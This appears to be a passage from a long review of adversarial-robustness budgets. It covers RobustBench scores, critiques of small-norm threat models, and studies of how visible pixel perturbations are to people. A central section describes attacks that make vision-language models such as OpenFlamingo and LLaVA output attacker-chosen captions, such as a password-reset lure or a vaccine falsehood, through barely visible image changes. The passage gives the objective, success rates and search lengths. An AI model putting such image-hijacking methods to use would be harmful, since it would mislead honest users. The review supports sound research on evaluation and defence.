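Their CIFAR-10 network also became a standard target. According to Croce and colleagues, researchers commonly tested new L-infinity attacks on it and on a model by Zhang and colleagues. The convention has become so exact that the public CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench has notes beside seven models, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, because their makers used 0.031 (7.9 levels) instead of 8/255. The difference is a tenth of a level, which is too small for an 8-bit image to store.

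### Four levels for ImageNet

The origin of 4/255 is less clear. The earliest models on RobustBench's ImageNet ranking date from 2019, so the value was probably in use by about then. When Croce and colleagues launched the benchmark, they set the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the hundred-category CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. They took these values from earlier work, reasoning that changes within these budgets should leave an image's true label the same.

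That reason supports 4/255 but doesn't single it out, because keeping the label the same only sets an upper limit, and 4/255 is well below it. A photograph of a dog almost certainly still shows a dog when no colour value has changed by more than four levels, but the same is true at one or two levels and most likely at eight. Kurakin and colleagues thought 16 levels mild enough for photographs. The label is most at risk where two categories differ only in fine detail, such as closely related breeds, but even there a few levels seem unlikely to change what an expert would say.

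Invisibility can't explain why the convention gives CIFAR-10 a larger radius than ImageNet either. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide, about 8 mm on the monitor with 0.25 mm pixels described earlier, so people have to enlarge it to see what it shows. Enlarging it seven times takes one-pixel stripes from 21 cycles per degree to 3, close to the range where vision is most sensitive. Noise in an enlarged CIFAR-10 picture should therefore be easier to see than noise in an ImageNet photograph at its normal size, and a researcher choosing radii by visibility would probably have given CIFAR-10 the smaller one.

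The smaller radius may have been meant to keep the two benchmarks about equally hard for the models. ImageNet photographs have 49 times as many colour values for an attacker to change (150,528 against 3,072), and in the linear account, small changes are dangerous because there are so many inputs. Halving the radius compensates for only part of this. For a linear unit that takes the whole image as input, the attack's advantage over the picture grows with ε times the square root of n. Matching the advantage that 8 levels gives on a CIFAR-10 image would require an ImageNet radius of about 1.1 levels, and 4 levels gives 3.5 times that advantage. Real networks aren't single linear units, so this is only a rough indication that the ImageNet task is the harder of the two.

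Critics have also objected that the benchmark's changes are too large. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questioned the CIFAR-10 task at 8/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes a well-behaved classifier, reports two of the criticisms, that the benchmark's attacks alter images so much that the changes are easy to detect and that the results depend on image resolution. If the changes are easy to detect, 8/255 fails as a standard of invisibility, but this would not affect the claim about labels.

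RobustBench has no ranking at 1/255. Researchers still use that budget in separate experiments, for example in attacks on models that write captions.

### Scores at 4/255

RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step sizes. The third looks for the smallest change that makes the model predict a chosen wrong class, and the fourth queries the model without using gradients. Each attack runs only on images the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks, and robust accuracy is the share of all test images that remain correctly classified after the fourth.

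Models without adversarial training do extremely badly under attack. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on the ranking has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.0% under attack at 8/255. In *Beyond Accuracy*, nearly all such models scored below 10% under AutoAttack, and the researchers switched to milder attacks because such uniformly low results made the models hard to compare.

Adversarial training helps considerably. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined all 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench and found that their accuracy averages 46.69% under attack at 4/255. The best of them, MeanSparse Swin-L, correctly classifies 62.12% of images under attack and 78.80% of unaltered photographs. The newest model in the collection dates from 2024, so better results may now be possible.

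Even as a measure of that model, the score may be a few points too high. MeanSparse is added to a network that has already had adversarial training, and it suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. This step can hide the gradient from an attack that depends on it. On the CIFAR rankings, RobustBench also lists results from a stronger attack that replaces the step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. The apparent improvement disappeared under this attack in all three cases.

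| Ranking, at 8/255 | Original model | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The CIFAR-100 figures also come from RobustBench. Bunzel's ImageNet figure is from AutoAttack alone. If the stronger attack lowered the ImageNet model's score by as much as it lowered the scores of these three models, the ImageNet score would be about 59% or 60%.

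AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of the network by Mądry and colleagues only slightly, from the original 45.8% to 44.04%. Four other models on the CIFAR-10 ranking, all described in papers about making classifiers more robust, keep less than 2% accuracy under the same attack.

Resistant models are also less accurate on unaltered photographs. Bunzel compared each resistant ImageNet model with a conventionally trained model of the same design and found that the resistant one was 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The most accurate conventional model reaches 91.0%, 12.2 points above MeanSparse Swin-L, although part of that gap comes from differences in design and training data.

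Researchers still use the 4/255 setting. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) used four models adversarially trained at 4/255 to generate its test pictures, and took another 17 robust models from RobustBench's ImageNet ranking.

### Whether attackers need small changes

By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted well over fifty defence papers that used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the test set and can change it only within a small norm. They asked who would attack a real system under those restrictions and went through the scenarios the papers offered.

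The most common scenario was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light, and defeats every classifier. Another scenario was a number plate altered to fool a traffic camera. A misread plate could send a ticket to the wrong driver, who can challenge it and have a person look at the photograph, so obscuring the plate would work better for the attacker. If a cheque is forged, a bank employee compares the image with the payment as soon as anyone complains. In each case the attacker has easier options, and it matters little whether the change to the image is visible.

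Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that errors from visible changes matter as much as errors from hidden ones and may be more common. Nobody watches the inputs to a system that checks millions of faces, since the point of automating it is to avoid that work, so an obvious alteration can get through as easily as a hidden one.

Gilmer and colleagues also described the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered images. By Bunzel's figures, the defended model MeanSparse Swin-L gets 21.2% of unaltered ImageNet photographs wrong, so an attacker would need about five tries on average. The most accurate conventional model gets 9% wrong, so the attacker would need about eleven.

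Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, disagreed with the rest on this point, and the paper includes his view. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method produces an error on demand from almost any photograph, and the altered image often fools other models too. An attacker who waits for natural mistakes can only use the ones that happen to occur. He proposed weighting accuracy with and without an attacker by how often one is likely to be present. In an example he took from earlier research, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the images.

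That makes the test set attack less damaging to the case for small-norm defences, but it doesn't answer the stop sign example. Croce and colleagues respond to the wider criticism by accepting that resistance to small perturbations isn't sufficient, but they maintain that it is necessary. In one sense this is plainly right, because a model that fails at 4/255 can't withstand every change that leaves the content intact. It has also made a mistake that needs explaining, whether or not any criminal would exploit it.

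It is harder to argue that this robustness is necessary for security. If an attacker can cover the sign, blocking attacks that change each pixel by at most four levels may not make the car any safer, and the loss of accuracy on unaltered images could make it less safe. One side seems to be asking whether a model has learned what a dog looks like, and the other whether a particular system is secure.

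Croce and colleagues also list uses of small-norm training unrelated to attackers. Researchers have used it to help models adapt better to new tasks, to help people interpret what a model responds to, and to stabilise the training of image generators. Croce and colleagues cite evidence that it can also protect against kinds of perturbation absent from training.

Gilmer and colleagues recall that Goodfellow and colleagues meant the small-norm problem as a toy problem. It was easy to score because any image close enough to a labelled one could be given the same label, and the hope was that its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues saw little sign of this. They took the digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within the radius it was trained for, and altered only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of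 the changes. The digits remained perfectly readable, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier. This typically took six attempts and required no access to the model's weights.

These results can both be true, because training may protect a model against perturbations similar to those it was trained on but not against very different ones, such as a line drawn across the picture. Even so, they make it difficult to treat a score at 4/255 as a measure of general robustness.

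## A captioning model attacked at 1/255 and 4/255

The scores so far come mostly from image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of categories. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so an attacker can try to make it write a sentence of their choosing. Schlarmann and Hein (2023) tried this at 1/255 and 4/255 in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*.

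The attacks targeted OpenFlamingo, an open-source model with 9 billion parameters. Its image encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a language model uses them to write a caption one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The attacks were white-box, meaning they used the model's weights, which anyone can download.

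### The honest user

Schlarmann and Hein considered an attacker who alters a picture and puts it where other people will find it. An honest user then shows the picture to a model, asks what is in it, and gets a reply the attacker chose, perhaps false news or a link to a malicious website. The model is usually right about pictures, so the user may well believe it. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to produce something its makers have forbidden and doesn't care what the image looks like.

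The plan fails if the user notices something wrong with the picture. Schlarmann and Hein raised this objection to a study from the same year that put no limit on the changes, and kept their own budgets small for that reason.

The user never sees the original picture, so the change only has to go unnoticed by someone with no reason to look for it. The attacker also chooses the picture, and can choose one full of gravel and leaves, which hide changes better than clear sky. This makes the captioning attack a better case for small budgets than the altered stop sign, although in the terms of Gilmer and colleagues the picture only needs to look unsuspicious.

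In some of the uses that Schlarmann and Hein worry about, an attack could succeed even if the perturbation were visible. They mention tools that describe the surroundings to visually impaired people, and software that writes news articles from images. A blind user can't see the perturbation at any size, and an automated newsroom may have nobody looking at the images. A sighted user can compare the caption with the picture, and an absurd caption will raise suspicion even if the picture looks clean. So a small budget matters most when a sighted user gets a believable caption.

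### Wrecking the caption

The simpler attack is untargeted. It takes a correct caption and looks for the perturbation that makes the model least likely to write it:

maximise −Σ log p(yₗ | earlier tokens, x + δ), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, yₗ is the caption's l-th token, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. Schlarmann and Hein searched for perturbations with APGD, the self-adjusting version of projected gradient descent that AutoAttack also uses. They ran 500 steps per image on 1,000 images from each of four collections.

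Schlarmann and Hein scored captions with CIDEr, which compares a model's caption with captions that people wrote for the same image. It counts the runs of consecutive words they share and gives less weight to runs that are common across the whole collection, so matching "herd of elephants" adds more to the score than matching "a man". Scores start at 0 and have no fixed maximum. The best captioning model of the time scored 155.1 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. To estimate the score of useless captions, Schlarmann and Hein shuffled 1,000 human captions among the wrong images 100 times and got an average of 3.01.

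| Task | Unaltered | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
| OK-VQA questions (accuracy) | 34.72% | 1.92% | 1.14% |
| VizWiz questions (accuracy) | 17.94% | 3.05% | 2.06% |

About 90% of the drop in the COCO score already occurs at 1/255. The captions still score somewhat better than shuffled ones at that level, but they score worse at 4/255. This can happen because a shuffled caption still describes an everyday photograph and shares stock phrases with the correct caption, while the attacked model's caption may do neither. In one example at 1/255, the model described a row of elephants as a kitten, and at 4/255 it captioned a photo of giraffes in a zoo by repeating "spider web".

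OpenFlamingo can also take a few captioned example images before the one it has to describe. With four examples, its COCO score on unaltered images rose to 94.56, but attacking only the final image at 1/255 still lowered the score to 11.30.

### Choosing the caption

For the targeted attack, Schlarmann and Hein replaced the correct caption with one of their own and minimised the same sum to make the model as likely as possible to output that caption. They counted the attack as successful only if the output contained the exact caption.

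The model produced "Please reset your password" in 51.66% of cases at 1/255 and in 100% at 4/255. "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" was much harder to elicit, at 4.00% and 83.80%. One reason is that the model has to produce every token in turn, so the probabilities multiply. If each word had a 90% chance, the model would produce a four-word sentence in full 66% of the time and an eight-word sentence 43% of the time. Near misses were also uncommon at 1/255, where outputs for the longer sentence averaged only 10.04 on BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100.

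The paper also reports higher rates at 1/255, 86.00% and 23.20%, when the model was given four example images and the attacker altered those as well as the final image. But a stranger who posts one picture on the web doesn't control the other images in the conversation. When the attack changed only the final image, the rates were 53.20% and 4.3%, about the same as with no examples.

All of these rates depend heavily on how long the search runs. Schlarmann and Hein checked this at 1/255 on 100 COCO images:

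| Search steps | CIDEr, untargeted attack | Success, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

Every row uses a budget of one level. A researcher who stopped after ten steps would have concluded that nobody could make this model output a chosen caption, but the success rate was still rising at 5,000 steps. Schlarmann and Hein used 500 steps for their main results because they had limited compute, so 51.66% and 4.00% are best read as minimums.

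The single-step attack in the first row left most of the caption score intact, whereas against classifiers at small budgets a single step often does nearly as much harm as a full search. This suggests that OpenFlamingo's response is far from linear even within one level.

### "Imperceivable" and "hardly visible"

Schlarmann and Hein call the attack at 1/255 "imperceivable" in their abstract. Later, they describe the perturbations at both budgets as "hardly visible", especially at 1/255, and say an honest user is likely to miss them. The two claims differ because some people can see a change that is hardly visible.

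The researchers tested no viewers for either claim. Their evidence is a pair of demonstration images in which readers can look for the change themselves. The contrast thresholds discussed earlier support the weaker claim somewhat for pixel-by-pixel noise at 1/255, and less at 4/255. Ripples that span many pixels would be easier to see, and the paper doesn't report how much of each pattern its perturbations contain.

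The label has stuck all the same. *PA-Attack* (2026), a method for attacking image encoders, describes 2/255 and 4/255 as "strict imperceptibility constraints".

Schlarmann and Hein also don't mention rounding their images to whole levels or saving them as files, which an attacker would have to do to put them on the web. This probably matters little at 4/255, but at 1/255 rounding could undo part of the attack.

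One of their side experiments hints at what rounding might do. They kept only the largest 60% of the changes in each perturbation. The COCO score under the untargeted attack rose from 9.59 to 24.99 at 1/255, and from 1.69 to 3.65 at 4/255, so the model still did very badly. The targeted attack with the password sentence stayed strong at 4/255, but at 1/255 it needed more of the perturbation to stay effective. Rounding differs from this deletion because it also enlarges every change above half a level. Still, the untargeted results would probably hold after rounding, while the 51.66% seems less likely to. An attacker who knew about the problem could search in whole levels from the start, as Kurakin and colleagues did with classifiers.

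Many websites also compress uploaded pictures, usually as JPEGs, which can change colour values by more than one level. None of the OpenFlamingo results cover this compression.

### Newer models at the same budgets

Researchers have moved from OpenFlamingo to LLaVA, which connects a CLIP encoder to a different language model, and then to newer families such as Qwen-VL and InternVL.

LLaVA is no more robust. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, and its COCO caption score fell from 121.6 to 7.9 at 2/255 and 4.1 at 4/255. Its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 76.7% to 7.7% at 2/255 and 1.5% at 4/255.

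Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, got a very different result with a larger LLaVA on 500 questions from the same set. Accuracy at 2/255 fell only from 87.4% to 80.4%. They ran five search steps at that budget, where Wang and colleagues ran at least a hundred, and their scoring was lenient, since it accepted any answer that contained a reference answer or formed part of one. Their largest budget was 255/255, which lets an attacker replace the photograph with any picture, yet LLaVA still got 51.4% of the questions right. People can guess some of the answers without seeing the photograph, especially to yes-or-no questions, but an attack with that much freedom should have lowered accuracy further. The small drops are probably due more to the weak attack than to the model's robustness.

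The same caution applies to their figures for Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Its accuracy fell by 6.6 points at 2/255 and 10.4 points at 4/255, but it started at 42.8%, whereas Meta reports 75.2% on the full set. Fox and colleagues attribute most of that gap to their own set-up, for example the format of the prompts.

Some of the newest work uses budgets below one level. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) attacked three models with budgets from 0.002 to 0.005, which is about 0.5 to 1.3 levels if their pixel values run from 0 to 1. They chose this range so that the descriptions roughly kept their meaning at the lowest budget and the attacks' results differed clearly at the highest. At 0.003, about three-quarters of a level, their strongest attack turned Qwen2.5-VL's description of a coastal scene into nonsense and led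 LLaVA-1.5 to describe a photograph of an ambulance as an unrelated car crash.

An 8-bit file can't store a change of three-quarters of a level. So on that scale, the experiment measures how sensitive these models are, and a third party couldn't post the images unaltered.

In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) used a budget of 1/255 to change a model's internal values rather than its output. In some vision-language models, a few internal values for one small region of the picture jump to thousands of times the typical size. Ngnawé and colleagues found these spikes in 10 of the 25 models they examined, including versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. In nine of the ten, they could switch the spike on or off by changing each colour value in the picture by at most one level. The exception was Molmo2-8B, where an attack at 4/255 removed the spikes from 88% of the images.

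In one case the largest value went from 204 times the typical size to 19,628 times, and the model answered "cheese" before and after. Across the attacks, 93% to 100% of yes-or-no answers stayed the same. The search never tried to change the answers, so these results don't show that recent models give stable answers at 1/255. The experiment does show that a change of one level is still enough to transform a large internal state in models released two years or more after OpenFlamingo.

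Models seem to differ in how easily an attacker can make them produce a chosen output. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B resisted targeted attacks at small budgets but not at larger ones, while the success rate against Phi-3.5-Vision stayed around 2% at every budget. Phi may be resistant, or the attack may suit it badly. OpenFlamingo also looked immune after ten steps, so apparent resistance may reflect a weak attack.

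### Replacing the encoder

Much of the weakness seems to come from CLIP. Wang and colleagues tested it alone, as a classifier, on eleven image datasets. Its average accuracy was 76.4% on unaltered images and 0.0% on images attacked at 2/255.

That suggests the vision-language model could be repaired by training its encoder on adversarial images and then putting the encoder back. Researchers have several ways to do this training. TeCoA trains CLIP to match attacked images with the names of their categories. FARE uses no labels. It trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same output that the original CLIP gives the unaltered image. DAFT, from Wang and colleagues, has a similar aim but also trains on full captions.

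Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that keeping the new encoder so close to the old one limits how resistant it can become. They trained LLaVA to work with encoders that had been adversarially trained on web-scale collections of images and captions. The larger encoder is AdvXLCLIP-H.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | Measured by |
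|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.6 | 7.9 | 4.1 | Wang and colleagues |
| TeCoA | 90.9 | 41.3 | 32.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| FARE | 107.8 | 56.9 | 45.2 | Wang and colleagues |
| DAFT | 105.3 | 59.9 | 48.1 | Wang and colleagues |
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.30 | – | 12.86 | Malik and colleagues |
| FARE | 108.69 | – | 67.22 | Malik and colleagues |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.66 | – | 109.73 | Malik and colleagues |

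All the figures are CIDEr scores on COCO. The two groups' results aren't directly comparable, because Malik and colleagues used a weaker attack at 4/255, with one run of 100 steps against a single correct caption. Ordinary CLIP scored three times as high under their attack as under the other group's. Malik and colleagues also retrained FARE on different images and at a higher resolution.

The 109.73 is therefore probably too high. At 8/255, Malik and colleagues ran both a single search and a stronger, multi-stage one, and AdvXLCLIP-H scored 87.79 under the first and 57.23 under the second. Even so, 57.23 is higher than any score Wang and colleagues measured at 4/255, half the budget. The encoder also lost nothing on unaltered COCO photographs, whereas resistant ImageNet classifiers usually lose several points of accuracy. Its size may be part of the reason, since AdvXLCLIP-H is larger than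 the CLIP it replaces, but a version the same size as CLIP still scored 120.31 on unaltered images and 102.26 at 4/255.

More resistant encoders also stop attackers from choosing the caption, at least at 4/255. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports a targeted attack of 5,000 steps at 4/255 that succeeded against ordinary LLaVA but failed against every version with a resistant encoder. Malik and colleagues used 10,000 steps on 25 photographs, with three target captions each. Nearly every attack on ordinary LLaVA worked at 4/255, FARE gave partial protection, and LLaVA with one of the web-scale encoders largely resisted the attacks.

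The order of training matters. When Malik and colleagues kept the ordinary CLIP and adversarially trained the rest of LLaVA, the average caption score on unaltered images dropped from 100.3 to 54.8. The strong attack at 8/255 still reduced the score to zero, apparently because the language model can't recover information the encoder has already lost.

Malik and colleagues tested only encoders at 1/255, by using them to classify images. Encoders with web-scale adversarial training did clearly better than those trained on ImageNet alone. Malik and colleagues don't report caption scores at that budget, so OpenFlamingo's fall from 84.01 to 9.59 has no direct counterpart.

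### An attack that fits one model

An attacker who posts a picture usually doesn't know which model its viewers will use, and may not have access to that model's weights. The attack then has to transfer from another model, and transfer often fails at small budgets.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, measured the loss at a budget of 0.01, about 2.6 levels. They altered a screenshot of a web page to maximize models' uncertainty about the next token of their reply, measured as the entropy of the 50 most likely tokens. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely. They divided this entropy by the entropy for the unaltered screenshot or for one with random noise, whichever was higher, so a ratio of 1 means the attack achieved nothing.

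When they computed one perturbation on four open models and tested it on those same four, the average ratio reached 2.30. When they computed perturbations on two models from one family and tested them on a model from another, the averages fell to between 1.09 and 1.13. The commercial models they tried, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0, described the web page correctly.

With no limit on the changes, the best averages were 5.08 on the models used in the search and 1.65 on unseen ones. GPT-5.1 and several other commercial models then invented scenes that weren't there, but a person would see an image full of noise. At both 1/255 and 4/255, most of the effect disappears on an unseen model. The effect at 1/255 is smaller to begin with, and on an unseen model it is close to zero.

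The linear account of small perturbations suggests why. In the earlier example of a single linear unit, the attack worked because every change had the right sign for its weight. Suppose a second model has weights of the same size, but their signs match the first model's at only 55% of positions. The changes push the wrong way at the other 45%, so the total shift is only a tenth as large (0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10). The attacker would need a change of ten levels to shift the second model as much as one level shifted the first. Real networks aren't single units, but many of the signs will usually differ between two models with different encoders and training data.

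Each model also resizes the picture to its own input size, which blends neighbouring pixels and can blur away a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next.

Malik and colleagues have evidence that these perturbations are closely tuned to one exact calculation. When they added random noise to attacked images before giving them to ordinary LLaVA, its scores rose from near zero to about the level of the resistant models. The noise lowered scores on unaltered images only slightly. It also brought CLIP's output for an attacked image closer to its output for the original, raising their similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. Much of the benefit remained when the attacker planned for noise, but not when the attacker could adapt fully to the defence.

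Hoscilowicz and Janicki used a basic 50-step attack and left open whether more advanced methods would transfer better. An attacker may also have access to part of the model, because many vision-language models use a public image encoder. *PA-Attack* attacks this encoder without access to the language model. At 8/255, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about images, from 73.3% to 57.0%.

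## Same-or-different judgements and what the L-infinity norm misses

Schlarmann and Hein judged the visibility of their captioning attacks from sample pictures. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested visibility on viewers at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They wanted to limit attacks by a measure closer to human vision than a pixel norm, so they needed to know how visible existing attacks were.

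### Two pictures, one second each

The participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In each trial they saw an ImageNet photograph and either an altered version of it or an exact copy, in random order. Each picture appeared for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them. The participants then said whether the two were the same or different. They called 4.1% of the identical pairs different, which is the false-alarm rate.

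| Budget | Called "different" | Corrected for false alarms | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pair | 4.1% | 0% | – |
| 2/255 | 7% | 3% | 30.4% |
| 4/255 | 11% | 7% | 44.3% |
| 8/255 | 39% | 36% | 55.7% |

The last column shows how often the attack fooled a classifier adversarially trained against it. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 more than tripled the share of pairs called different but increased the attack's success rate by only 11 percentage points. The experiment did not test 1/255.

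Laidlaw and colleagues report about 1,000 judgements per condition, but their total of 14,000, divided among seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, gives about 670. Each pair of images received about five judgements, so a condition covered roughly 130 different pairs, and repeated judgements of one pair provide less evidence than judgements of different pairs. The result at 4/255 is far enough above the false-alarm rate to hold despite this, but the three-point gap at 2/255 could plausibly disappear with another set of photographs.

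### Correcting for false alarms

Some viewers say "different" when they have seen nothing, so the raw 11% overstates how often people saw the change. Suppose viewers really see it in a share d of the altered pairs and always report it. In the other pairs they see nothing and say "different" at the false-alarm rate f, just as they do with identical pairs. The share they call different is then:

p = d + (1 − d) × f

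Solving for d gives the correction:

d = (p − f) / (1 − f)

At 4/255 that is (0.11 − 0.041) / (1 − 0.041), or about 7%.

The formula assumes that a viewer either sees the change or gets no information about it, and that a viewer who misses a change is exactly as likely to say "different" as one looking at two identical copies. The 7% is also an average, so it could mean that every altered picture had a small chance of being noticed, or that nearly everyone noticed the changes in a few pictures with smooth skies and nobody noticed the rest.

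Seeing a difference may also be a matter of degree. In signal detection theory, a standard account of such judgements, every pair gives some impression of difference, even an identical pair, and viewers say "different" when the impression passes their own cut-off. A false-alarm rate of 4.1% implies a strict cut-off, so viewers would not report weak impressions. In the simplest version of the theory, the results at 4/255 imply that the average impressions from altered and identical pairs differ by about half a standard deviation. If half the pairs were identical, viewers equally ready to give either answer would then be right about 60% of the time, whereas the all-or-nothing formula predicts only 52% for the same viewers.

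On either account, these viewers did better than chance at 4/255, so the attack was not strictly imperceptible to them. But they still judged about nine out of ten altered pairs to be the same.

### Short looks and hardened classifiers

The one-second viewing time and the blank screen between pictures probably both lowered the detection rate. One second is too short to search a photograph for the smooth areas where noise is easiest to see. The blank screen means viewers have to compare the second picture with their memory of the first. Without it, the changed pixels would flicker when the altered picture replaced the original, and people are good at spotting flicker.

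Other features of the study probably raised the detection rate. Participants saw the original every time and knew they were supposed to compare, and viewers generally find more changes when they know to look for them. Participants also used their own screens at uncontrolled distances, which could have raised or lowered the rate.

Laidlaw and colleagues also used unusual attacks, computing each one on a classifier trained to resist it so that they could compare the attacks' strength at a given visibility. Perturbations computed on such classifiers tend to follow the edges and parts of objects, while those computed on ordinary classifiers look more like fine grain. Coarser patterns are easier to see on a plain background, but changes are hardest to see along edges, so it is hard to say which kind of perturbation is more visible overall. The 11% was measured on only one kind of 4/255 perturbation,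 and an attack on an ordinary classifier or on OpenFlamingo could give a different figure.

### Turning up the change until someone notices

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, let viewers control the size of the change. A just noticeable difference is the smallest change at which a person reports that a picture looks different from the original. If a norm measures visibility, all just noticeable changes to one photograph should have the same norm, whatever their pattern.

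The L2 and L-infinity norms both belong to a family called p-norms:

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

When p is 2, this is the L2 norm. As p grows, the largest change counts for more, and the limit is the L-infinity norm. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used such norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception. The rest gave no reason.

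Their experiment used three photographs, each 299 by 299 pixels, of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants pressed the right arrow key to make the change one step stronger and the left arrow key to undo a step, as far back as the original. They were told to stop as soon as the change became noticeable. Each photograph had ten patterns of change. Eight were artificial and moved a chosen set of colour values by one level per step, raising values below 128 and lowering the others. The other two came from the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, both computed on the classifier Inception-v3.

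They recruited 68 experienced Mechanical Turk workers and kept 42. To check attention, they added four trials in which the photograph stayed clean until the twentieth step and then turned very noisy. They dropped anyone who stopped outside steps 18 to 22 in any of these trials.

| Photograph | Values changed | Median just noticeable change |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 × 12 rectangle in the centre (288 values) | 35 levels |
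| Cat | 101 × 101 square in the centre (30,603 values) | 12 levels |
| Cat | 288 red values scattered at random | 62 levels |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 levels |
| Panda | 288 red values scattered at random | 57.5 levels |
| Panda | All three colours of 96 scattered pixels (288 values) | 31 levels |
| Panda | 101 × 101 square in the centre (30,603 values) | 6 levels |
| Panda | Whole picture (268,203 values) | 9.5 levels |

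In each of these patterns, every changed value moves by the same number of levels, so that number is the L-infinity norm. The norm at which people noticed the change ranges from 12 to 62 for the cat photograph alone, so no single L-infinity budget can mark the boundary of visibility.

No p-norm can fit participants' judgements perfectly, though another might do better than L-infinity. Two patterns of changed red values on the cat show this. When s values each change by a levels, the p-norm is a × s^(1/p). Both patterns change 288 values, so for any p, their norms are equal only when the values change by the same number of levels. Participants needed 62 levels when the values were scattered but 37 when they surrounded the eyes, where people tend to look. The p-norm doesn't depend on position, so it can't account for this difference.

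In the panda's last two rows, participants noticed a change to a square in the middle sooner than a change to the whole picture. For any finite p, the order should be the reverse, because changing more values by the same amount gives a larger norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square, which a change to the whole picture lacks, stood out against the black and white animal.

They also looked for the norm whose value varied least across all the versions of a photograph with just noticeable changes, and found it was the 3-norm. This norm gives large changes more weight than the L2 norm does, but still depends on how many changes there are. Even so, its value varied a good deal, and three photographs are weak evidence for recommending it.

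### A four-level attack on the panda

The same data let us estimate how visible a real attack is at close to 4/255. On the panda, the median participant stopped the fast gradient sign attack when the changes added up to 1,068,581 levels, an average of 3.98 for each of the 268,203 colour values. The method moves nearly every value by the same amount, so the largest change must also have been about four levels. Roughly half of these participants had therefore reported a difference by the time the attack reached 4/255. Goodfellow and colleagues changed their panda image by a quarter of that amount.

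On the macaw image, the median participant noticed the projected gradient attack at an L2 norm of about 1,049, a root-mean-square change of two levels per value. When every value moved toward mid-grey instead, which only softened the contrast, the median was 4,402, or 8.5 levels per value. The contrast change had to be about four times as large as the attack before the median participant noticed it.

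Half the participants noticed the change by about four levels, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues found a corrected rate of 7% at 4/255. Differences between the tasks explain much of the gap. Participants who controlled the change knew it was coming, could look for as long as they liked, and could step back and forth between versions. The picture changed in every one of their trials, so there is no false-alarm rate to subtract, and some may have stopped when they merely expected to see something. The attacks also differed, as one came from an ordinary classifier and the other from hardened ones. The median is also for a single photograph, with large plain areas where grain would show.

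### Ratings in a controlled room

Online studies don't control the screen or the viewing distance. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) tested 18 people in a calibrated laboratory, after checking their eyesight and colour vision. The viewers sat about seven picture heights from the screen. For a picture 299 pixels high, that gives about 37 pixels per degree of visual angle, similar to an ordinary monitor at 60 cm.

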